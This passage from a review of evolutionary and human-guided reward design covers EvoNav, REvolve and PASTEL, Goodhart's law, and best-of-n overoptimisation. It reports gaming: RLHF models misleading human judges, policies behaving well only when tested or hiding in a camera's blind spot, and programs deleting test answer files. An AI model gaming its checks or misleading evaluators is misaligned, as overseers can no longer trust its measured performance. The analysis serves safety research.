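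The final comparison used the same policy network and training method for every reward. CARD, one of the alternatives, is another system in which a language model refines reward code. These results are for people who sometimes change their destination:

| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Time spent intruding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.35% | 7.88% | 2.77% | 4.18% |
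| Eureka | 86.71% | 10.03% | 3.26% | 7.26% |
| CARD | 91.35% | 6.12% | 2.53% | 7.20% |
| EvoNav | 93.22% | 4.47% | 2.31% | 7.71% |

EvoNav's robots had the fewest collisions, but they spent almost twice as much time as robots trained on the hand-written reward in places where the simulation predicted that people were about to walk. When people kept to their destinations, the difference was larger, with EvoNav's robots intruding in this way 8.89% of the time and the others 3.06%. The scene that Zhao and colleagues use to illustrate their method shows the opposite of these averages, with the robot trained on the hand-written reward intruding on people and EvoNav's robot keeping its distance.

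All three automated methods increased intrusion, so the cause is probably not specific to evolution. The rule that guides EvoNav's first stage does not account for intrusion. If the later measures included it, they carried too little weight to keep it down. Whether this is a bad trade depends on what the designers want. A robot that often cuts across people's paths without touching them might be acceptable in a warehouse but unwelcome in a hospital.

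A designer who wants to limit intrusion can include that goal in the search. In *ERFSL* (2026), users turn each requirement into a numerical objective, such as zero constraint violations, and each objective gets its own term in the reward. A language model then adjusts the weights of the terms based on the training results. This helps only with requirements the user has stated.

### The fitness still has to express what the designers want

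Moving the specification from the reward to the fitness function helps because the fitness function only has to score the finished policy, while a reward has to guide an agent that cannot yet do the task.

But defining a good policy can be just as hard. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which concerns a racing game, notes that success may be too vague or complex to define as a number. Its search therefore runs without access to the fitness function.

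Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a task score may not match what people intend. They had a person describe in words how a simulated humanoid's running should improve, and Eureka revised the reward accordingly. They then asked 20 people to compare videos of a humanoid trained on the revised reward with videos of one trained on Eureka's original best reward. A large majority preferred the first, although it ran a little more slowly. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

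Designers can also read the evolved reward before they use it, as Cheng and colleagues recommend. This is practical for a formula with four terms but harder for Eureka's code. Some of Eureka's best rewards correlate negatively with the human-written ones, so an unfamiliar term may be a useful discovery or a mistake. Designers who left a hazard out of the fitness may also not notice that it is missing from the reward.

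## Human judgement as the selection criterion

When designers cannot write a fitness function that expresses what they want, they can ask people to watch the candidates and choose which ones survive. Choosing is easier than writing such a function, but it takes up people's time.

### Interactive evolution

*Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) defines interactive evolutionary computation as replacing the fitness function with a person's choices. Most such systems follow Richard Dawkins's Blind Watchmaker program, in which a user repeatedly picks from a set of candidate designs. Artists and musicians often use the method because beauty is subjective. *Multi-agent evolutionary systems for the generation of complex virtual worlds* (2016) adds that users can change their criteria partway through and redirect the population. This helps people who find out what they want by looking at examples, but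 it also means that early survivors met different criteria from later ones.

The main drawback of using human judgement is the attention it requires. The genetic algorithm in the earlier filter experiments could run up to 15,000 episodes, and a person who watched each for 30 seconds would need 125 hours. In practice, people tire after relatively few generations. They then choose more slowly, and their choices get worse as they lose concentration.

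Designers can show people fewer candidates, share the work among several judges, or restrict the search to plausible candidates. They can also train a model of people's choices. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes models that update after each human choice and act as the fitness function for the generations between choices. The user gives up some direct control, and the model may fit the latest choices too closely or not closely enough.

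### REvolve

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, share the judging among several people and use their choices to evolve reward functions. One generation works like this:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as code. At first it works from a description of the task and a list of the simulator's variables. In later generations it either changes one component of an existing reward or combines the best components of two.
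2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each reward.
3. Ten volunteers each watch 20 pairs of video clips, with each clip lasting 30 to 40 seconds. They choose the better clip in each pair or declare a tie, and tick boxes to say which aspects of the behaviour were satisfactory and which need improvement.
4. The Elo system, which chess players use for rankings, turns the choices into ratings. These are the fitness scores.
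5. A reward joins the population if its rating is at least the average of its group. There are 13 groups, which occasionally exchange members to preserve variety. When a reward becomes a parent, GPT-4 also receives the judges' comments on it.

Each policy starts with a rating of 1500. If policies A and B have ratings σ_A and σ_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

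and A's rating then changes by 32 × (result − E_A), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. When two new policies meet, the winner rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. A policy rated 1600 that loses to one rated 1400 drops by about 24 points, whereas a win would have earned it only 8. The ratings come directly from the comparisons, so the search does not optimise a model that predicts what the judges would say.

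Seven generations required 1,400 comparisons. If the two clips in a pair play side by side, each judge watches about 10 to 13 minutes of video per generation. Training for the driving task took much longer, about 50 hours per generation on 16 graphics processors. Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds.

They tested REvolve on three simulated tasks: driving a car through a neighbourhood, making a humanoid run and using a robot hand to open a door. They compared it with rewards written by experts and with Eureka, which revises only the best reward in each round. Both REvolve and Eureka received human choices and comments. In the "Auto" versions, a hand-written score replaced the choices and training statistics replaced the comments. A new group of judges then compared the best policy from each method, which produced these ratings:

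| Source of the behaviour | Driving | Humanoid | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

New judges ranked REvolve's policies first among the trained policies in all three tasks, so the policies' success does not depend only on the tastes of the judges who selected them. The margins over Eureka with human feedback are modest. The gap of 29 points on the humanoid task implies that people would choose REvolve's policy about 54% of the time, and the gap of 76 points in driving implies about 61%. Hazra and colleagues do not report the number of new judges or a margin of error.

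The hand-written scores provide another check, because REvolve's human judges did not select on them. REvolve scored higher than REvolve Auto on all three tasks, even though REvolve Auto selected for those scores. This is encouraging, but the judges also wrote comments, which could explain the difference by giving GPT-4 better instructions. The scores also cover things the judges could see in the clips, such as speed and collisions.

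Hazra and colleagues tested only the driving task in new situations, and without human judges. They used the best rewards to train new cars in two unfamiliar settings. In the first, with a different landscape and similar traffic, the car trained on REvolve's reward drove for an average of 1,146 of 1,500 steps, against 759 for Eureka's. In the second, with heavier traffic, it lasted only 135 of 1,000 steps, against 99 for Eureka's, while the human driver completed all 1,000. The hand-written score hardly reflects this gap between car and human, at 0.68 for the car and 0.75 for the human. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the car's vision sometimes missed oncoming traffic. Because they trained a new car in each setting, these tests also do not show how the policy the judges approved would behave there.

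REvolve's search can also work without people. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six published methods of automatic reward design. Its version of REvolve, which used benchmark scores instead of human judges, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. Some of REvolve's success therefore probably comes from keeping a varied population of rewards.

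### Evolving policies against a model of the judge

*Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a learned model of the user's choices as the fitness function. The policies are decision trees, which pick an action through a chain of simple tests that a person can read. The model computes a tree's fitness as a weighted sum of four features: its return, depth, number of leaves, and whether it uses a particular observation or action. The model learns the weights from the user's choices.

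The algorithm, PASTEL, starts with trees that imitate a trained network, then alternates between asking questions and evolving trees:

1. It removes any tree for which another is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. Comparing such a pair would reveal little about how the user weighs one feature against another.
2. It picks two of the remaining trees to show the user. It keeps three estimates of the weights and looks for the pair where the two possible answers would change those estimates in the most different directions.
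3. The user chooses a tree, and the algorithm updates the estimates.
4. For each estimate, a genetic algorithm evolves new trees by swapping branches between parents and by changing, rebuilding or removing branches. The new trees join the pool for the next question.

If the two trees have features f and f′, each estimate θ of the weights changes according to

θ ← θ + α · (o − p) · (f − f′)

where p is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first tree, o is 1 if the user does and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the step.

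In a simplified case with two features, return and simplicity, one tree scores (0.9, 0.2) and the other (0.7, 0.8), and both weights start at 0.5. The fitnesses are 0.55 and 0.75, which gives p = 0.45. If the user still picks the first tree and α is 1, the weights become about 0.61 and 0.17. The first tree's fitness is now 0.58 and the second's is 0.56, so the next round of evolution puts more emphasis on return.

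Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on CartPole with 20 questions and on PotholeWorld, a simple driving task, with 40. They scored the chosen trees relative to the best result the same evolutionary search reached using the user's true weights, which was set to 1. PASTEL averaged 0.99 on CartPole and 0.98 on PotholeWorld. Without evolution, choosing only from the initial trees, it averaged 0.89 and 0.94.

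Another variant collected all its feedback before evolving any trees. This made no difference on CartPole, but the score on PotholeWorld fell to 0.72. Milani and colleagues explain that the initial PotholeWorld trees were poor, so the comparisons were between bad options and gave the model little information about good ones. This suggests that designers should keep consulting people as evolution produces new kinds of policy.

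However, no people took part in the experiment. The users were simulated with 35 sets of weights, which covered every way to divide a total of 1 among the four features in steps of a quarter. These simulated users judged trees by the same four features and the same kind of weighted sum that PASTEL assumes, with some random errors. The results therefore show that PASTEL works when its assumptions about users are correct, but not whether those assumptions are correct for real people. Milani and colleagues also report that PASTEL tolerates inconsistent answers. But according to their formula, the setting they call hardest makes the answers most consistent, so this result is hard to interpret.

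A weighted sum may poorly represent the preferences of someone who cares about a limit. In the earlier torque example, no fixed weight on cost ranked the right policy first. A preference model whose only features were return and cost would have the same problem, however many questions the person answered. Milani and colleagues note that well-chosen features can capture more complicated preferences. The amount by which torque exceeds the limit would be one such feature, but the designer has to think of including it.

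A model's errors also matter more once evolution optimises for its score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that reducing people's preferences to a score does no harm if the score still ranks the options correctly. But if it ranks some too high, selection increasingly favours them, and an error that was rare among the first candidates can become common among the survivors.

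### What judges can and cannot see

Human selection can reward qualities that nobody knows how to define. Hazra and colleagues give the example of good driving, which people can often recognise without being able to write down what makes it good. They also argue that designers who could write a good fitness function could write a good reward just as easily. A fitness function is usually easier to write than a reward, but designers often cannot write either for a quality like natural movement.

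*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides some evidence for this. Two of its authors watched policies from several automatic searches and rated whether each completed its task and whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. None of the searches had selected for naturalness. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of the 67 policies scored above 75% of the benchmark's maximum, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The illustrated examples flailed wildly when they were supposed to walk or crawl. Human judges would probably have rejected these policies.

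The same study includes a harm that is much harder to see. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Someone comparing videos might see only that the robot reached the right spot.

The raters' judgements of task completion correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on Meta-World, where a robot arm does tasks such as pressing buttons, but at only 0.36 on the patient-care tasks and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. The paper attributes the low figures to quantities that are hard to judge by eye, such as force and speed. But a low correlation does not show whether the raters or the benchmark was wrong, and on HumanoidBench the benchmark was at least partly at fault.

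An automatic judge doesn't tire, but it can miss the same things as a human judge. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to choose among trained racing policies. The resulting agent performed about as well as the best existing ones. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, however, a model of this kind scored clips in which the camera angle hid the relevant outcome, and the researchers noticed only when people inspected the clips.

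Selection can make human judges' blind spots more serious, because policies that only look good survive alongside those that are good. Evidence comes from language models trained with gradients. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. RLHF increased approval by 6.0% and 9.4% in two question-answering experiments and by 14.3% in programming, but barely improved correctness. People also became worse at judging the answers, with error rates rising from 42.9% to 58.5% and from 40.8% to 48.2% in the question-answering experiments, and from 31.3% to 45.7% in programming.

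REvolve trained only 112 policies in each search, so selection had fewer opportunities to favour behaviour that misleads the judges. The effect may therefore be smaller, but Hazra and colleagues did not measure it.

Letting judges see the consequences of a model's advice can help. *RLHS* (2025) bases its feedback on a simulation of those consequences. In a study of shopping scenarios with human participants, the resulting model received higher ratings in hindsight than one trained with ordinary RLHF, and it also did better on a separate measure of its true value to users.

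### Experiments that withhold the intended objective

A direct test of human selection would choose a measure of the intended objective in advance, keep it out of selection, and then apply it to the surviving policies. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with people selecting candidates in an evolutionary search. Milani and colleagues measured success with weights hidden from their algorithm, but their users were simulated. *RLHS* involved real people and a separate measure of value, but it trained its models with gradients.

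Other recent experiments have kept a measure out of automatic selection. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolves the code that surrounds a language model and helps it write secure programs. One variant got a perfect score on the 30 tasks used for selection, compared with 46.7 for the original code, but its security gains did not carry over to other tasks. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) keeps a program if it beats the previous best on a visible set of configurations, then tests the final program once on a hidden configuration. Selection alone produced programs that gamed the visible test.

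But a measure not used for selection can also improve. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote the code of an agent that carries out AI research. The agent could see one set of scores while it worked, but the system kept a rewrite only if it improved the results on hidden data. Over a single eight-day run, the rate of reward hacking on a type of task not used for selection fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent developed by human engineers. Selecting on hidden data may have helped, because tricks that improved only the visible scores gave a rewrite no advantage.

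Human selection could use a similar safeguard. In the driving task, judges could watch each car on streets where it had not trained, and the researchers could separately record something the clips did not show clearly, such as how close the car came to pedestrians.

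## What selection on an imperfect measure can guarantee

Designers can check whether the surviving policies do what they intended by testing them on measures that were not used in selection. They can also estimate what to expect beforehand with simple calculations, based on how closely the fitness measure tracks the intended objective and what kind of errors it makes.

### How much of a high score to believe

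Suppose that measured fitness and intended value (how well a policy does what the designers want) follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6. On average, the fittest of 100 random policies is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on fitness. Its expected intended value is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Selection therefore helps on average, but the selected policy still has about a 4% chance of being worse than the average policy in intended value. The fittest of 10,000 would on average be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean on fitness and 2.3 on intended value.

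Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If fitness is the intended value X plus an independent, normally distributed error Z, then

expected X = mean of X + (fitness − mean fitness) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With a correlation of 0.6, the last factor is 0.36. In standard deviations of X, the fittest of 100 policies scores about 4.2 above the mean, but a designer who expected to gain that much would get only 1.5, measured in the same units. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

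### Why the calculation fails in the tails

Under these assumptions, higher fitness always means higher expected intended value. This may not hold if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies. Suppose one policy in 1,000 gets a fitness of 10 by exploiting a fault in the simulator, although its intended value is −3. The other policies are as before.

| Policies compared | Chance that at least one exploits the fault | Expected intended value of the fittest |
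|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.18 |

The fault lowers the correlation across the whole population only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.54, so the correlation is little help in detecting it. A random sample of 100 policies would probably not include any that exploit the fault.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome of selection depends on the tail of the error's distribution. In one case, the intended value is limited to a fixed range and the error follows a power law, so extreme errors are fairly common. As selection becomes stricter, the expected intended value rises, then falls back to that of an unselected candidate. They calculate that with this kind of error, selecting fewer than about the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the measure and the intended value have a correlation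 of 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result without the fixed range. If the error is independent of the intended value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, extreme selection does no better than choosing at random. If the error has a light enough tail and the intended value has no upper limit, extreme selection raises the intended value without limit.

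Kwa and colleagues also tested the scores from two reward models for language models. Most of the tests suggested light tails, and one was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but they note that real errors are probably not independent of the intended value. In the simulator example, for instance, the large error occurs only in bad policies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that such a dependence can make the expected intended value fall without limit, even if the errors average zero at every level of intended value.

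They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much its recommendations change a user's tastes. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Of 100,000 settings, the one that ranked highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four variants in 2018, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. All four can occur when a genetic algorithm selects robots:

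| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure contains error, and selection favours the error along with the goal | A robot wins partly because its test episodes were easy |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal among ordinary policies but not at extreme scores | Faster robots do better until they are too fast to stop |
| Causal | The measure and the goal are correlated, but raising one doesn't raise the other | Careful robots have quiet motors, so selection for quietness also keeps careless robots with quiet motors |
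| Adversarial | An agent games the measure | A robot slows down only when it detects the test |

The correlation calculation describes the regressional variant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this variant is the easiest to handle, because designers can use Bayes' rule to discount a high score. However, if every policy is measured equally well, discounting lowers what the designers expect from the winner but does not change which policy wins. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the goal can change suddenly.

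The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law usually refers to an agent that games the measure on purpose. A genetic algorithm can produce the same behaviour in policies that don't plan, because policies that happen to do well on a flawed test leave more offspring.

### Whether a test's misses are inherited

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 policies violate a rule. A test rejects no compliant policies and misses 5% of the violators, so 900 compliant policies and 5 violators pass. Breaking the rule also raises fitness, so the violators leave 1.5 times as many offspring as compliant policies. Together, the test and the fitness advantage multiply the odds of picking a violator by 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, from 100:900 to 7.5:900.

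The effect of further generations depends on why the test missed those five. If each violator has a 5% chance of behaving well during a test, the misses are independent from one generation to the next, and each generation multiplies the odds by 0.075 again. A population of 1,000 would contain about eight violators after one generation and, on average, fewer than one after two. Mutation would keep producing a few more. If 1% of the offspring of compliant policies violated the rule, violators would settle at about 1.1% of the population before each test and 0.05% after it.

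But suppose the five passed because they enter the hazard only where the test camera cannot see, and their offspring inherit this habit. The offspring will pass too, so the odds now grow by a factor of 1.5 in each generation. Starting from 5:900, violators make up 42% of the population after 12 generations, a majority after 13 and 95% after 20. If no new kinds of violator appear, the test rejects no agents after the first generation, even as the share of violators grows.

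A more accurate test of the same kind only delays this. If the test missed 1% of violators instead of 5%, one violator would pass, and its descendants would be a majority after 17 generations unless its line died out by chance.

Real tests are likely to have both kinds of miss. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a consistent error in a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model trained on it kept exploiting this error until training collapsed. That training was gradient-based, but evolution can exploit a consistent error too. In one case, digital organisms evolved to respond to the test itself.

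### What 500 clean episodes establish

After evolution ends, designers can test the chosen policy on new episodes. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in 500 independent episodes is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.6%. If the test finds no violations, designers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.6%, by the same reasoning as the Seldonian test described earlier. A rate of 0.6% would still mean about 60 violations in 10,000 episodes.

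The bound does not hold for the episodes used in selection. Suppose the algorithm tries 1,000 policies on 500 episodes each, all with a true violation rate of 1%. Each policy has about a 0.66% chance of a clean record, so about six or seven will have one by luck. If the designers choose one of these and apply the formula to its record, they will wrongly conclude that its violation rate is below 0.6%. On 500 fresh episodes, the same policy would have a clean record less than 1% of the time. Gao and colleagues describe this kind of overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

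Designers can allow for testing several finalists by requiring more confidence for each one. If they pick ten before seeing the new episodes and require 99.5% confidence for each, 500 clean episodes bound a finalist's rate at about 1.05%. They can then be at least 95% confident that the bound holds for every finalist that passes. However, the bounds cover only what the test can detect, so the robots that use the camera's blind spot would pass every time.

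### Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues compared selection with gradient-based training on the same imperfect measure. The selection method, best-of-n, generates n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. It resembles one generation of strict selection, except that the candidates are answers instead of policies and the winner has no offspring.

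Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers for a small model's score, the proxy, and checked them against the large model's score, which they called the gold score. To optimise the answers, they used either best-of-n or PPO, the gradient method from earlier experiments.

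To describe how far optimisation had moved the answers from the original model's, they used the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n they calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 when n is 100. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score fitted these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

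Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it, and each method has its own values. With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak were at n = 100, the gain would disappear at about n = 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000.

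Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. But when Gao and colleagues compared the methods at the same proxy score, they looked much more alike, so the larger divergence does not mean that reinforcement learning was safer. It started with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise.

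A penalty on divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings. Larger reward models and more labels helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Like best-of-n, a genetic algorithm selects from a set of candidates. But best-of-n always draws its candidates from the original model, whereas a genetic algorithm breeds each generation from the survivors of the last. Small changes can therefore accumulate, as they do in reinforcement learning, so even a search with a small population can move far from where it started.

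### What later work changed

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed is common but not universal. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the true reward in best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction once. It can therefore also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* explains why a small divergence does not guarantee safety. A small change can concentrate on an exploit that was already easy to reach, while a large change may lead to behaviour that the proxy scores accurately. Which method does worse depends on where the proxy's errors are.

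A proxy can also suit one method better than the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can do worse than a less accurate one in gradient-based training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points to one reason, which is that the gradient provides little signal if the rewards vary too little. It also proves that some ranking errors are harmless or even helpful to a gradient learner. A genetic algorithm that selects by rank is closer to best-of-n, because it uses only the order of the scores.

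Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of human feedback affects the outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a divergence of K, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Optimising further than the data supports therefore brings no more benefit and may do harm. More data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. The rule fitted Aouad and colleagues' experiments well, although log M without the square root did about as well for the smallest reward model. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train any policies. They also used the gold score to find each peak, which designers without a gold score cannot do.

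### Fresh tests, several measures and weaker selection

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests some possible remedies on a simulated robot arm. A trained policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time, a simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. With an accurate simulator, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 10.3% with 1 proposal to 4.5% with 75. When the simulator's predictions contained errors, it fell only to 9.1%.

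In some tasks, more proposals led to more violations. In one group with simulated people nearby, the violation rate rose from 10% to 18% as the number of proposals increased from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it showed the effect strongly, and each percentage comes from only 50 episodes.

They also tried a version of feasible-first ranking, which considers only proposals that the simulator predicts to be safe. When the predicted positions of objects were noisy, it chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with 5 proposals and in 161 with 75. Part of this increase may come from decisions where none of the first five proposals looked safe, which the 5-proposal count leaves out. Even so, no rule that relies on the simulator's predictions can reject an action that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe.

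Fresh tests help if their errors differ from those of the old tests. New random episodes remove the advantage of policies that were lucky in the old ones, but if the camera's blind spot stays in the same place, the same violations still go undetected. The designers would have to move the camera or measure something else, and even then selection can adapt to the change. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), new feedback brought one type of reward model back in line with expert scores, but reinforcement learning over-optimised the updated model within 200 steps each time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews other work, which found that retraining reward models slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round.

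Combining several measures helps to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose designers average four measures, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the intended value. If their errors are independent, the average has a correlation of 0.83, and the fittest of 100 policies has an expected intended value of 2.1 instead of 1.5. If the measures share half of their error variance, the correlation is 0.69 and the expected value is 1.7. Two tests that each miss a different 5% of violators could together catch them all, but a second test that misses the same 5% catches no additional violators. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which combining several reward models substantially reduced over-optimisation in both best-of-n and PPO.

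Changing the weights of existing measures is less reliable. Khattar and colleagues adjusted the weights on safety and progress to suit each type of simulator error. With 75 proposals, this cut violations to 4% in the tasks with people nearby. Across all held-out tasks, it made little difference for one type of error and worsened both safety and task success for another.

Weaker selection gives less weight to the single highest score. Khattar and colleagues drew a proposal at random, with higher-scoring proposals more likely to be drawn. When the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, this method reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% and raised the share of tasks completed safely. The best selection strength differed between types of error, and very weak selection lost most of the benefit. Khalaf and colleagues have a method for choosing the strength, but it requires some measurements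 of the true reward.

Weaker selection also gives designers more time to find a fault in a test. If the violators in the camera example left 1.1 times as many offspring as the other agents instead of 1.5 times, the test would still pass all of them, but they would take 55 generations to become a majority instead of 13.

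## Recorded cases in which selection favoured a proxy

Researchers have seen evolution exploit imperfect fitness measures for decades, but they long shared these stories mostly by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, with the researchers involved as co-authors. Few of these experiments used reinforcement learning, but they selected candidates by a fitness score, as a genetic algorithm applied to reinforcement-learning agents does.

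### Fitness functions that left something out

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that moved their joints. He hoped they would push themselves along with limbs or snake-like motions, but he set their fitness to their average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

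Height helped because a taller body moves farther when it falls. If a 10-metre pole tips over, its centre moves about 5 metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over ten seconds. A 20-metre pole averages twice that, and neither needs any control. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to settle before the measurement began.

Changing a fitness measure to close a loophole can leave the same loophole open in another form. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, with fitness measured as the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that never moved. He then changed the fitness to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. Some scores rose nearly tenfold. Height was still rewarded, because a creature with a heavy "head" on a long pole could kick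 its foot off the ground and fall head first, swinging the foot high into the air.

A candidate can also meet every stated limit and still be useless. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that did twice as well as two earlier designs and met all the formal specifications, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for the fastest gait of a six-legged robot at every combination of foot-contact times. They expected to find nothing for the combination in which no foot ever touches the ground, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. That gait would have fully met a limit on foot contact intended to protect a floor.

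In another case, researchers blocked a robot arm's commands to open and close its gripper, much as an action filter would, and expected the arm only to push a small box around. The search found a way to strike the box so that it forced the fingers apart and stayed gripped between them, without a command to open.

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, distinguishes reward hacking from negative side effects, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. If the robot's fitness is the number of messes it cleans up, it may make new messes to clean, which is reward hacking because the office doesn't get cleaner. If it cleans properly but breaks a vase on the way, the broken vase is a negative side effect that the fitness function didn't account for.

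Lehman points out that side effects rarely appear in evolutionary robotics because the simulated arenas usually contain only walls and objects needed for the task, so there is nothing to break. The absence of side effects in such an arena is therefore little evidence of how a policy would behave in an office.

### Faulty measurements

Sims's fitness function measured velocity correctly, but in other experiments the measurement failed. In one experiment with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the test awarded a perfect score when the files were missing, so the other programs received perfect scores too.

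GenProg also repaired a sorting program whose test checked whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which counted as in order. In another project, researchers limited each program's processor use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. These stayed within the limit because a sleeping program does no computation.

Simulators provide many similar opportunities, because they only approximate the world. These are some of the cases that Lehman and colleagues describe:

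| Intended behaviour | Fault | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Swim | Calculation errors accumulated during fast movements | Creatures that twitched small body parts and shot through the water |
| Crawl with a soft body | The simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells | Tiny bodies that sank into the ground between steps and moved when the simulator pushed them out |
| Brake a landing aircraft gently | A force too large to store could roll over to zero | Controllers that applied enormous force and scored almost perfectly |
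| Play the video game Q*bert | After a particular sequence of moves, the game stayed on the first level and kept awarding points | A policy that scored nearly a million, when the previous record was about 24,000 |

In the aircraft case, the controllers that would have done the most damage received some of the best scores. Robert Feldt, who ran the experiment, became suspicious because near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, when he had expected the problem to take many generations. He might have mistaken the same fault for progress if it had raised scores slowly.

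More accurate measurements can prevent some of these failures, but they often take more resources. Lehman gives the example of testing how dirty a carpet is before and after a robot cleans it. Measuring how much dirt the robot picks up is easier, but a robot selected for that might knock over a plant to get more dirt. If a person only glances at the room, selection could favour a robot that hides messes under a rug. Lehman suggests training a model to predict the more accurate measurement, and making the real measurement only on the candidates where it would be most informative. He also notes that researchers tend not to pursue or publish experiments where no easy measure works, so the field has little experience with them.

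### A test that differed from normal operation

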